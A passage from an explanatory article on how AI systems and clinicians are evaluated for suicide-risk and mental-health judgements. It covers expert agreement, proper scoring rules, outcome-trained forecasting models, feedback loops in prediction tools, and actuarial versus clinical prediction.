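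On new answers, two experts' agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.83 on the type of source an answer cited and 0.72 on whether the answer was politically neutral. An AI judge then reproduced the settled labels well, with F1 scores of 0.81 for source type and 0.86 for neutrality, where 1 means catching every case without false alarms.

The experts' rules clearly contained something that the AI didn't work out for itself. Two AI coding agents that had to write their own rules for judging sources had kappas of 0.03 and 0.30 with the experts on spotting bad sources, compared with 0.79 for the judge that used the experts' rules. That judge did less well on whole answers, where its scores for overall sourcing had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts'.

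Telling a newspaper from a think tank is close to a matter of fact, so good agreement on that task is weak evidence that experts would agree about chatbot responses in a crisis. Neutrality is a fairer comparison, because the rules for judging it depend on choices that people dispute. For example, a model that argues for one side at the user's request counts as neutral, and a model that refuses counts as failing. Goldfarb and colleagues accept that reasonable people might draw the lines elsewhere and that another panel might have produced different labels. They also admit that settling every dispute with a single label discards ambiguity that may matter.

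| Source | What the experts judged | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | Single answers about mental health, on eight broad factors | −0.20 to 0.21 |
| Mock and colleagues | Simulated chats with teenagers | 0.55 |
| Goldfarb and colleagues | Political neutrality of news answers | 0.72 |
| Bentley and colleagues | Simulated chats with users, many at risk of suicide | 0.77 |

These studies used different answers and different scales, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the two highest come from teams that wrote detailed rules and worked to make raters apply them consistently. Jafari and colleagues kept their calibration short because they feared that longer discussion would measure conformity to the group instead of independent judgement. Both approaches are reasonable, but they measure different things. Experts can often apply the same rule once somebody has chosen it,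 but that doesn't show developers whether the experts would have chosen it themselves.

### What to do with the disagreement

Jafari and colleagues still want developers to use expert ratings, but with some changes, the easiest of which is to report reliability separately for each factor. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support from chatbots, with a kappa of 0.80 on soothing but only 0.40 on endorsement. One overall figure would have hidden that difference. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) goes further. It breaks a good reply into five narrow features, such as naming the danger or giving a specific helpline, and measures agreement on each.

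Developers should do this and also publish the spread of the scores, since an ICC means little without it. They should repeat the exercise for each new model, because good agreement on one chatbot's answers doesn't guarantee good agreement on another's. In Jafari's study, the psychiatrists disagreed most about GPT-5's answers when scoring boundaries and about Grok-4's when scoring empathy.

Using fewer points on the scale is another easy fix. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of how to rate medical answers, reduced a five-point scale to three points because the finer distinctions added variation without adding value. This change wouldn't have resolved the disagreement between A and C, whose 4s and 2s would still fall on opposite sides of the middle.

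A second proposal is to have raters state their outlook before they begin, so that each score comes with a label such as "safety first". This would be useful if psychiatrists with the same stated outlook gave similar scores, but a study with one psychiatrist per outlook can't show whether they do. The harm scores are a reason to doubt that labels would help, since someone told only that A put safety first probably wouldn't have guessed that A saw more harm than C and less than B.

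Jafari also wants developers to keep the separate scores. "Preserve the disagreement. Don't average it away," she says in an article from Stanford University (2026), which recommends modelling each outlook separately and using it where it fits best. Keeping the scores takes almost no effort, and it lets a later developer see that an average of 3 came from a 4 and a 2. But the chatbot still has to send one reply. A crisis line could choose the outlook that suits its callers. A general chatbot often can't tell whether a user is curious or in danger, and Jafari and colleagues concede that switching between outlooks during a conversation is an unsolved problem. Separate scores do make the choice of outlook visible, whereas developers who average the scores make that choice without anyone noticing.

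The researchers also suggest that when experts disagree about a case, it should go to a human reviewer or the chatbot should behave more cautiously. A reviewer who can see more of the conversation may well settle some disputes, but one who sees the same text as the first three psychiatrists only adds a fourth opinion. Because a live chatbot replies within seconds, the developer would also need software that predicts which replies experts would dispute. Defaulting to caution would favor A's outlook, since A would usually want a cautious reply, while B worries that such replies drive people away. Jafari and colleagues themselves warn that cutting a supportive conversation short to refer someone elsewhere may do the most harm to people who can't get professional care.

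### Scoring an AI against a range of experts

Instead of choosing one expert's answer as correct, a developer can ask whether the AI disagrees with experts any more than they disagree with each other. Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, did this for diagnosis. Seven physicians each read 360 medical consultations and gave three possible diagnoses for every patient, and so did eight language models. The basic score is a ratio:

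relative score = average agreement between the AI and the experts / average agreement between pairs of experts

A score above 1 means the AI agrees with the experts more than they agree with one another. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 1.15 when only the first diagnosis counted, and Llama-405B scored 0.88.

The ratio doesn't penalize an AI for disagreeing with one arbitrary physician, but an AI can score well just by siding with the majority, as with the disputed X-rays. Suppose 60 percent of physicians favour one diagnosis in every case and 40 percent favour another. Two physicians chosen at random agree 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). An AI that always gives the more popular diagnosis agrees with a random physician 60 percent of the time, so it scores 0.60/0.52, or 1.15, even if that diagnosis is always wrong.

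Kopanichuk and colleagues also offer an "optimistic" version of the score, which divides the AI's agreement with its closest expert by the agreement between the two experts who agree least. This version is much too generous. If the three pairs of experts on a panel agree 40, 50 and 60 percent of the time, and an AI agrees with the three experts 45, 30 and 30 percent of the time, its average score is 0.70 but its optimistic score is 1.13. By the optimistic standard, all eight models were good enough to join the panel on their first diagnosis, including three with average scores of 0.88.

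Weilnhammer and colleagues used a simpler method in one of their analyses of the 112 psychiatric cases. In 62 cases, at least 75 percent of the clinicians chose the same level of urgency, and only that level counted as correct. In another 48, nearly all the clinicians were split between two neighbouring levels, and either counted as correct. The researchers left out the remaining two. This seems a sensible way to avoid marking a chatbot wrong for giving an answer that many of the clinicians chose.

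Accepting either of two urgency levels when clinicians are split can still hide a consistent bias. 97 percent of the chatbots' mistakes overstated the urgency, judged by the levels the researchers had set in advance. A chatbot that always picked the more urgent of the two acceptable levels would get full marks on all 48 split cases, even though it would send many people to urgent care when half the clinicians would have let them wait.

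Both methods also become easier to pass as the experts disagree more. That is tolerable for urgency because most clinicians were within one level of each other. But on boundaries, one psychiatrist gives an answer a 4 and another gives it a 2, so almost every chatbot would pass a test that accepted anything in between.

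## Scoring AI against what later happened

A developer can test an AI's predictions of suicide attempts by scoring them against what later happens. This doesn't require expert judgment, unlike scoring chatbot replies, where experts may never agree on what a good reply is.

The developer first defines the event and the time window precisely enough that two people reading the same records would agree on whether the event happened. "A suicide attempt treated in hospital within 90 days of discharge" is precise enough, but "a deterioration" is too vague. The AI then gives a probability for every patient, and the developer stores these probabilities where nobody can change them. The developer compares them with the outcomes only after the window has closed for every patient, including those given low probabilities, since the attempts that the AI missed will be in that group.

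### Why honest probabilities score best

The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome across all patients. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives as the score of an unskilled forecaster.

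Suppose that 10 percent of a group of patients will attempt suicide, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. A forecaster who gives each patient a 10 percent risk scores 0.81 on those who make an attempt and 0.01 on the rest. The average is 0.09, and any other estimate would give a worse one.

| Stated risk | Average Brier score | Average error without squaring |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
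| 10% (the truth) | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 30% | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

If r is the true risk and p the stated one:

average Brier score = r(1 − r) + (p − r)²

The first term comes from luck, and no forecaster can avoid it. The second penalizes stating anything other than the true risk. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting an honest probability. The rule in the last column of the table omits the squaring and isn't proper. Under that rule, the best strategy is to tell every patient in the group that they are at no risk.

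The logarithmic score, which is also proper, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens after a forecast of 0.1 percent, the logarithmic penalty is about ten times as large as after a forecast of 50 percent, while the Brier penalty is about four times as large.

Like plain accuracy, a Brier score makes a tool look better than it is when the event is rare. In *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021) tested a tool at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicide attempts within 30 days. Its Brier score was 0.001, but there were only 129 attempts for 115,905 predictions, so a tool that gave everyone a risk of zero would also have scored 0.001. A Brier score is more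 useful when compared with the score from giving every patient the base rate.

### The AI against the clinician

Outcomes can show that an AI is better than the experts who were supposed to check it. Suppose a clinician and an AI each assess the same 1,000 emergency patients, 100 of whom later attempt suicide. Both give 200 patients a 30 percent risk and the other 800 a 5 percent risk, but they put different patients in the 30 percent group.

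| Forecaster | Attempts among the 200 given 30% | Attempts among the 800 given 5% | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 60 | 40 | 0.080 |
| Someone who gives everybody 10% | – | – | 0.090 |
| Clinician | 30 | 70 | 0.095 |

The clinician ranks patients better than chance, since 15 percent of the higher-risk group made an attempt, compared with about 9 percent of the others. But the clinician's probabilities are too extreme for that modest skill, so they score worse than assigning every patient the base rate. The AI scores better than both, which a test that used the clinician's ratings as the answer key would not have shown.

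For a fair contest, both must predict at the same moment and from the same information, and neither should see the other's numbers.

### Training on questions that have been settled

Developers can use outcomes to train a model as well as to test it. Most of this work is about world events, because they provide thousands of questions with definite answers. One question, as of 15 January 2026, was whether the United States would announce an end to its 50 percent tariffs on Indian imports by the start of March.

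The model reads the question and some news from before the cutoff date, then writes several separate answers, each ending in a probability. A program scores each probability against the outcome, and nobody grades the reasoning that led to it. Training then makes answers like the better-scoring ones more likely.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model on 10,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket and 100,000 software-generated questions. On 1,265 later questions, seven runs of the model combined had a Brier score of 0.190 (lower is better). The model had scored 0.215 before training, and OpenAI's o1, which was probably far larger, scored 0.202. Polymarket's prices, which pool the bets of many people, scored 0.151.

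The way training scaled the rewards had a large effect on how extreme the model's forecasts were. The standard method divides the rewards for each question by their spread, so it penalizes a disastrous forecast little more than a slightly bad one. A model trained that way put 39 percent of its forecasts below 10 percent or above 90 percent, many at exactly 0 or 100. In one answer it wrote that "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1". Without the division, only 8 percent of forecasts were that extreme, though the model sometimes produced gibberish.

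*Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) warns that this kind of training tends to worsen calibration in practice, although in theory it should improve it. Several other teams have seen calibration improve. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that training halved a model's calibration error and cut its Brier score by 27 percent, after which the model did better than one seven times its size.

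The choice of scoring rule also matters more than the theory suggests. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained the same model on about 7,000 questions with each of five proper rules. Training lowered the Brier score from 0.186 to between 0.165 and 0.173, depending on the rule. Average calibration error fell from 0.110 to 0.043 with the logarithmic score, but only to 0.095 with a rule most sensitive to probabilities near 50 percent. That rule would probably be a bad choice for suicide risk, where nearly all the probabilities are close to zero. Most of these comparisons rest on a single training run for each rule, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

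Waiting for events to happen before scoring forecasts is slow. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) avoids the wait by using software to turn some 248,000 old news articles into about 52,000 questions about events after the model's training data ended. Many of the draft questions gave away their answers, and training on them without removing the hints made the model a worse forecaster. Rewarding only correct answers also damaged calibration. *FutureWorld* (2026) instead stores a model's forecasts, waits for the events to happen, then adds the rewards and trains the model on them. Three models trained this way improved over successive rounds.

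Some of the reported wins are less impressive than they sound. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a small model run its own web searches during training. On 265 new questions, it scored 0.254 (lower is better), while Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256 at about twenty times the cost. Both did slightly worse than answering 50 percent every time, which would have scored 0.25. The questions were difficult because the researchers had left out any that bettors considered nearly settled, but market prices still scored 0.189.

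Outcomes are also a poor guide to the quality of any single forecast. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out that a lucky guess can be right and a well-supported forecast wrong, so training on outcomes alone may reinforce bad reasoning. Most of the luck cancels out over thousands of questions, but much of it would remain in a dataset with a few dozen suicide attempts.

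### How AI compares with skilled forecasters

AI systems have roughly caught up with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, on questions about world events. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a test called ForecastBench, reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

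Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its main objection is sound. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, mostly working alone, and the institute compares new AI systems with them using a statistical extrapolation that it admits becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market prices they can see. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten the prices.

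The forecasting site Metaculus regularly has ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

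Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he has since changed his mind. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he attributes much of the models' success to effort, because an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. Specialised training also helps. In *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, published by Thinking Machines, the forecasting company Mantic reports that training on about 10,000 settled questions raised an open model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50 percent earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. The trained model matched the best general models it was tested against.

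### Waiting for rare events

Forecasts of world events can be scored on thousands of questions, many of which are settled within weeks, and the answers are public. Suicide predictions are harder to score because suicide is rare and the records are often incomplete.

Among discharged psychiatric patients, about 0.5 percent die by suicide in a year. To test an AI on 100 suicides, a developer would therefore need to follow about 20,000 of these patients for a year. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2025) puts the rate in the general population of the United States at 14.2 per 100,000 a year, so the same test there would take about 700,000 people. If the AI flagged 50 of the 100 people who died, its true sensitivity could still plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent.

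By the time the results arrive, the developer may have replaced the model. Walsh and colleagues collected their predictions between June 2019 and April 2020 and published in March 2021. A hospital's statistical tool can stay the same for that long, but a chatbot probably won't. The developer of a tool that reads medical records can save time by running the new version on old charts, as long as it sees only what was in each chart on the day of the prediction. This doesn't work for a chatbot's conversations, because a new version would have replied differently, and the user might then have said and done different things.

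Outcome data can also be incomplete or wrong. Walsh and colleagues couldn't count deaths by suicide because they had no cause-of-death records for the whole medical centre. They stopped following 1,326 patients who died of any cause within 30 days, and some of those deaths may have been suicides. They had to identify suicide attempts from diagnostic codes, which can be wrong. When researchers read the charts at Vanderbilt, they confirmed only 58 percent of the attempts coded under an older system, compared with more than 90 percent under the newer one.

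Checking the coded attempts removes false ones but doesn't find attempts that nobody coded, such as those treated at another hospital or not treated at all. If half of all attempts go unrecorded, a tool that correctly gives a group a 10 percent risk will appear to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. The problem is worse when attempts are missed more often in some groups than in others. If people without insurance tend to stay away from hospital, fewer of their attempts will be on record, and a model trained on those records will associate having no insurance with lower risk. Chatbot companies have even less to check predictions against, since they usually have no medical records of their users.

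A common way to get more events is to count hospital-treated self-harm instead of suicide. In the pooled studies of clinicians' predictions, about 14 percent of patients harmed themselves again, so a study would need only about 700 patients to record 100 events. But a tool that predicts self-harm well may predict deaths badly. The clinicians in Winnipeg, for example, seemed to predict attempts much better than deaths. Counts of hospital-treated self-harm also depend partly on who goes to hospital.

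### Outcomes depend on what people did

Even complete records show only what happened after the decision someone actually made. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and bail is a standard example. A court can find out whether a defendant it released committed another crime, but not whether a defendant it detained would have done so.

Hospitals face the same problem when they admit their most distressed patients. Suppose a hospital admits 100 such patients. At home, 20 of them would have attempted suicide, but after admission only 4 do. Of the 900 less distressed patients who go home, 54 (6 percent) make an attempt. A model trained on these records will predict a lower risk for the severely distressed patients, 4 percent, than for the others. If the hospital relied on the model to decide whom to admit, it would send home the patients who most needed to stay.

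Selective labels can also distort a comparison between an AI and a clinician. If the clinician admits a man whom the AI rated low risk, and the admission saves his life, his survival counts as a correct prediction by the AI.

Using a tool also changes the outcomes by which its developer will judge it. For example, a tool might flag 100 patients and correctly give each a 10 percent risk of attempting suicide. If nobody acts on the flags, 10 of those patients attempt suicide. If staff respond with help that halves the risk, only 5 do, and the tool's estimate appears too high.

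| What staff do for the 100 flagged patients | Attempts among them | Attempts among the other 900 | The tool's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 18 | 0.63 |
| Something that halves their risk | 5 | 18 | 0.56 |
| Something that raises their risk by half | 15 | 18 | 0.68 |

The tool makes the same predictions in all three rows. Its AUC is worst when the flags prevent five suicide attempts and best when they lead to five more attempts, perhaps because the response to a flag frightened patients away from care. A hospital that used AUC to decide which tools to keep would drop the one that prevented attempts.

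van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that this isn't a quirk of particular numbers. They assume that there are two kinds of patient, that staff used to treat nobody, and that staff now treat only those at high risk. In that situation a fall in AUC means that the tool did good, and a rise means that it did harm. They also prove that if a tool is well calibrated both before and after staff start using it to choose treatments, it hasn't changed any outcomes. Developers normally present stable calibration as a success.

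Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, call a tool that looks wrong because it prevented harm a "victim of its own success". Updating it on new data can then undo the benefit. In the example, the updated tool would estimate the flagged patients' risk at 5 percent. If that is too low to trigger help, staff will stop helping these patients, and their risk will go back up to 10 percent.

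Predictions can also make themselves come true when staff withhold treatment from people with a poor outlook. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a machine that does the work of a patient's lungs. A hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10 percent chance of survival, and a model gives patients who have had a stem-cell transplant 9 percent, so they don't get the machine and they die. When the developer retrains the model on these deaths, the model lowers the predicted chance to zero, even if the machine has since improved enough to save some such patients. A suicide prevention service with too few places could have the same problem if it turned away people whom a model rated as unlikely to benefit.

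### Separating the prediction from its effects

The simplest remedy is to run the tool silently before anyone uses it. Walsh and colleagues had their tool calculate suicide risk for 77,973 patients as they arrived at the hospital, but didn't show the results to staff. The AUC was 0.80, down from 0.90 in the data used to develop the tool. The probabilities were also off, partly because about a fifth of the people in the development data had attempted suicide, a far higher share than among patients seen in practice. The researchers used the first five months of results to correct the probabilities for the following months.

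Hiding the tool's scores from staff means that nobody gets a warning. During the test, 85 people made the 129 recorded suicide attempts, and staff never saw their scores. Hiding scores is easier to defend when, as here, nobody yet knows whether the warnings are accurate or whether acting on them would help. It also keeps the tool from affecting outcomes, but doctors' usual treatment still affects them. Walsh and colleagues think this may be one reason their tool did hardly better than guessing among psychiatric patients, who were already getting care meant to prevent suicide.

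Researchers use causal modelling to estimate what would have happened under a different decision. Suppose doctors admitted 80 of 100 very distressed patients and sent the other 20 home. To estimate the risk if all 100 had gone home, a researcher can count each of the 20 five times, so that they stand in for the whole group. This works only if the 20 were otherwise like the 80. If doctors sent them home because a relative had promised to stay with them, and nobody recorded this in the charts, the estimate will be too low. Balcarcel and colleagues therefore say that such models should ideally be trained on data from randomised trials, which few hospitals have.

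A randomised trial can test the AI together with the response it triggers. Some clinics or patients get both, others get the usual care, and the researchers count suicide attempts in each group. They don't need to know whether any particular prediction was right. If the predictions are accurate but the response doesn't help, the trial will show no benefit, which is what a hospital needs to know when deciding whether to buy the system. But trials are expensive and can take years, during which the patients, the treatments and the model may change.

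### The Vanderbilt trial

After the silent test, the Vanderbilt team tested its tool in a trial at three neurology clinics, where some patients have conditions that raise the risk of suicide. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model-Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, compared two ways of telling doctors that a patient was at high risk: a pop-up alert that interrupted their work and a passive note in the patient's electronic chart. Over six months the tool flagged 596 of 7,732 visits, about 8 percent, and a computer randomly assigned each flagged visit to one of the two.

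Doctors decided to screen the patient for suicide risk in 42 percent of the visits with an interrupting alert and 4 percent of those with a passive one. Doctors don't always follow through on a decision to screen, however. When the researchers read the charts, they found a written risk assessment for 22 percent of the visits with an interrupting alert and 4 percent of those with a passive one. A year earlier, when the same clinics had no alerts, the figure for similar patients was about 8 percent. The passive alerts therefore seem to have achieved nothing, while the interrupting ones probably changed what doctors did. Vanderbilt University Medical Center cautions that doctors who get too many interruptions may start to ignore them.

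The trial measured screening and was too small to measure suicide attempts. The researchers found no recorded attempts or suicidal thoughts in either group within 30 days. In the silent test, about 1 in 271 of the highest-risk predictions came before an attempt, and at that rate 596 visits would be followed by only about two attempts. Every flagged visit also got some kind of alert, so the trial couldn't have shown whether the AI was better than no AI.

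A trial would have to be much bigger to show this. Suppose 1 in 271 flagged visits would normally lead to an attempt and the alerts cut that by half, which is optimistic. Researchers would need about 12,700 flagged visits with alerts and as many without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. At the rate of the Vanderbilt trial, the three clinics would take about 21 years to reach that number.

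## Statistical tools as a replacement for expert judgement

A hospital that has recorded which patients later attempted suicide can use those outcomes both to grade an AI and to build a statistical rule, which psychologists call an actuarial tool. The tool may be a short checklist or a machine-learning model with hundreds of inputs, but it always gives the same risk estimate for the same recorded facts. For 70 years, some psychologists have argued that these tools should replace expert predictions. Their case is strong in general but less clear for suicide, where some tools easily beat clinicians and others do worse than asking the patient.

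### Formulas against clinicians

The psychologist Paul Meehl started the argument in 1954 with his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. By then, about 20 studies had compared experts' predictions with a formula's. In one of them, hospital staff predicted how patients would respond to shock therapy, and a formula did markedly better. The staff probably had an unfair advantage, because a staff meeting also judged how the patients had responded. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, credits him with showing that some critics were wrong to think the comparison was artificial.

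*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than clinicians on average. The formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. Clinicians did better in "not more than 5 percent" of 136 studies, according to a later preface by Meehl that Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The remaining studies, roughly half, were near ties. A near tie is still a reason to use the formula, because applying it to one more patient costs almost nothing.

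A formula can predict better than experts without carefully chosen weights. Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) describes an attempt to predict how professors at the University of Oregon would later rate 111 psychology graduate students. The inputs were each student's entrance test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their college. A formula with weights fitted to the data correlated at 0.38 with the professors' ratings. Putting the three numbers on a common scale and adding them up gave a correlation of 0.48. The admissions committee's ratings correlated at 0.19, although Dawes could check those for only 23 of the students.

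Equal weights can predict better than fitted weights because fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample. Dawes estimates that a researcher needs 15 or 20 cases for each input before fitted weights do better on new cases. Rare events probably require many more, so a clinic with ten risk factors and a dozen recorded suicide attempts may do better to simply count each patient's risk factors.

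Dawes thinks that experts are good at choosing and recording information but bad at combining it. His best example is a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom died. Expert doctors examined the patients' biopsies, recorded the features they saw and rated the overall severity of the disease. A formula that combined those features predicted how long the patients lived, but the doctors' overall ratings did not.

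His claim, though, covers only comparisons in which the clinicians and the formula had the same recorded facts. He could find no such study in which the clinicians did better. A clinician who interviews a patient has facts that nobody has written down, and the formula can't use them.

### What consistency is worth

An invented example shows how much a hospital can gain just by applying the same rule to every patient. Suppose the hospital can offer extra care to 150 of its 1,000 patients. Its rule gives a patient one point for each of three risk factors, and the hospital offers the care to everyone with three points.

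A clinician at the hospital uses the same three risk factors but applies them inconsistently. A third of the time she rates a patient one point too high, perhaps because the last patient worried her, and a third of the time one point too low. She flags everyone she rates at three or more.

| Points | Patients | Later attempts | Flagged by the rule | Flagged by the clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
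| 3 | 150 | 30 | 150 | 100 |
| 2 | 150 | 12 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 300 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 400 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 60 | 150 | 150 |

The rule's 150 patients include 30 of the 60 who will attempt suicide. The clinician's 150 include only 24, although she has all the information the rule uses. In effect, she has swapped 50 patients with three points, of whom 10 will make an attempt, for 50 patients with two points, of whom 4 will.

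Her exceptions would make the predictions more accurate if the 50 patients she moved up really were at greater risk than the 50 she moved down. The studies that Grove and colleagues pooled suggest that most of clinicians' exceptions don't improve accuracy in this way, although clinicians usually feel that theirs do.

### Tools against clinicians on suicide and self-harm

The most favourable result for a tool comes from Barwon Health, a regional health service in Australia. Tran, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Risk stratification using data from electronic medical records better predicts suicide risks*, studied 7,399 patients. Clinicians had assessed each patient's suicide risk using an 18-item checklist and an overall rating of low, moderate or high. The researchers built a statistical model from the patients' earlier hospital records, including diagnoses, emergency visits and changes of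 address. They compared the model with the clinicians' ratings on 2,488 patients they had set aside.

For serious attempts within 90 days, the clinicians had an AUC of 0.58 and the model 0.79. A three-level rating lowers the AUC somewhat because it leaves many patients tied, but when both had a specificity of 97 percent, the clinicians had flagged 8 percent of the patients who went on to make a serious attempt and the model flagged 28 percent.

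Tran and colleagues also built a model from the clinicians' 18 checklist answers plus basic facts such as age, and it too beat the clinicians' overall ratings. As with the Hodgkin's biopsies, the clinicians had recorded useful information but combined it badly.

The size of the gap is less certain. The checklist at Barwon was mainly a legal record that somebody had considered suicide risk, so clinicians may not have used their best judgement when filling it in. The researchers also adjusted the model until it performed about equally well on the patients used to build it and those used to test it, so the test wasn't fully independent.

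Clinicians did much better in a study at five English teaching hospitals in 2014 and 2015. It covered 483 visits after self-harm, 30 percent of which were followed by another hospital-treated episode within six months. The researchers tested five published risk scales. They also asked the clinician and the patient each to rate, from 1 to 10, how likely the patient was to self-harm again within six months.

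| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Clinician's answer to one question | 0.74 |
| Patient's answer to one question | 0.72 |
| Manchester Self-Harm Rule | 0.72 |
| ReACT Self-Harm Rule | 0.70 |
| Barratt Impulsiveness Scale | 0.62 |
| Modified SAD PERSONS | 0.58 |
| SAD PERSONS | 0.55 |

The differences among the top four could be due to chance, but both single questions clearly beat the bottom three scales. The Manchester rule reaches 97 percent sensitivity at its recommended cut-off, but only by flagging 85 percent of all visits, which gives a busy hospital little help in deciding whom to see first.

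This doesn't contradict Dawes, because the clinicians had just interviewed the patients and knew far more than the scales' few items could capture. They were also mostly experienced staff at hospitals with a research interest in self-harm, and more than half of the patients the researchers considered refused or were too unwell to take part. But it does show that using a formula doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. SAD PERSONS is almost a pure equal-weight rule, with one point for each of ten risk factors, and it did hardly better than guessing. Equal weights work only if the items predict the outcome in the patients being assessed. Some of the SAD PERSONS items, such as being male, are probably better at predicting who will die by suicide than who will return after self-harm.

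Aseltine, Sacco and colleagues (2025), in *Screening and Risk Algorithms for Detecting Pediatric Suicide Risk*, compared an algorithm with a questionnaire, not with a clinician's judgement. Staff at one American children's hospital asked most emergency patients aged 10 to 18 standard questions about suicide. The answers placed 8.1 percent of the 19,653 patients at moderate or high risk. The researchers then had the algorithm pick the same share of patients based on their age, sex, type of insurance, past attempts and recorded diagnoses.

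Of the 495 young people who later attempted suicide, the algorithm had flagged 50.7 percent and the screening 36.5 percent. Both had flagged 126 of them, only the algorithm had flagged another 125, and only the screening had flagged another 55. Relying on a flag from either one would have found 62 percent, but would also have flagged more patients overall.

The screening questions are about how a patient feels now, but the researchers counted attempts for up to two and a half years, which could favour an algorithm built on medical history. However, the attempts that only the screening caught didn't come significantly sooner than the others. The algorithm could also use diagnoses from the same visit, which a doctor might have entered because of the screening. Aseltine and colleagues checked this on patients from before the screening began, and the algorithm did about as well on most measures.

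### How study design inflates accuracy

Results like these have encouraged dozens of teams to build suicide prediction models. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 such studies, with 35 million records. The researchers reported sensitivities of 45 to 82 percent, specificities of 91 to 95 percent and positive predictive values of 6 to 17 percent, and concluded that the tools are too inaccurate to use in deciding who gets treatment.

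The 82 percent comes from case-control studies, in which researchers take people who have already harmed themselves and a comparison group who haven't, and test whether a model can tell the two apart. In a cohort study, researchers look at what happened to all the patients in some setting.

| Outcome and design | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, case-control studies | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 16% |
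| Self-harm, cohort studies | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Suicide, cohort studies | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 6% |

Case-control studies inflate accuracy in two ways. The first affects PPV, because the researcher decides how many cases to include. One Turkish study in the review had 218 participants, 45 percent of whom had attempted suicide, and its model had a PPV of 84 percent. In cohorts, Spittal and colleagues found that an average of 2.1 percent of people self-harm in a year. At that rate, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 12 percent. The table already includes this correction.

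The second problem, which that correction can't fix, is the choice of comparison group. The Turkish study compared emergency patients who had attempted suicide with healthy people. Almost any sign of illness or distress would separate those groups, but a hospital needs to tell one distressed patient from another. Judging by their titles, a few of the case-control studies also seem to have tested whether software could find self-harm that somebody had already described in the records. That is useful, but much easier than predicting self-harm.

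Even the PPV of 6 percent for suicide is probably an overestimate for most uses. It is based on 0.7 percent of patients dying by suicide within a year, but the rate among discharged psychiatric patients is only about 0.5 percent. In half of the 12 cohort results for suicide, fewer than 1 percent of the flagged patients died by suicide.

Some tools do much better than the average. *Predicting suicide attempt or suicide death following a visit* (Chen, Zhang-James and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that used Swedish national registers to predict suicide attempts and deaths within 90 days among young adults in psychiatric care. According to the review, the model had a PPV of 35 percent and a sensitivity of 47 percent.

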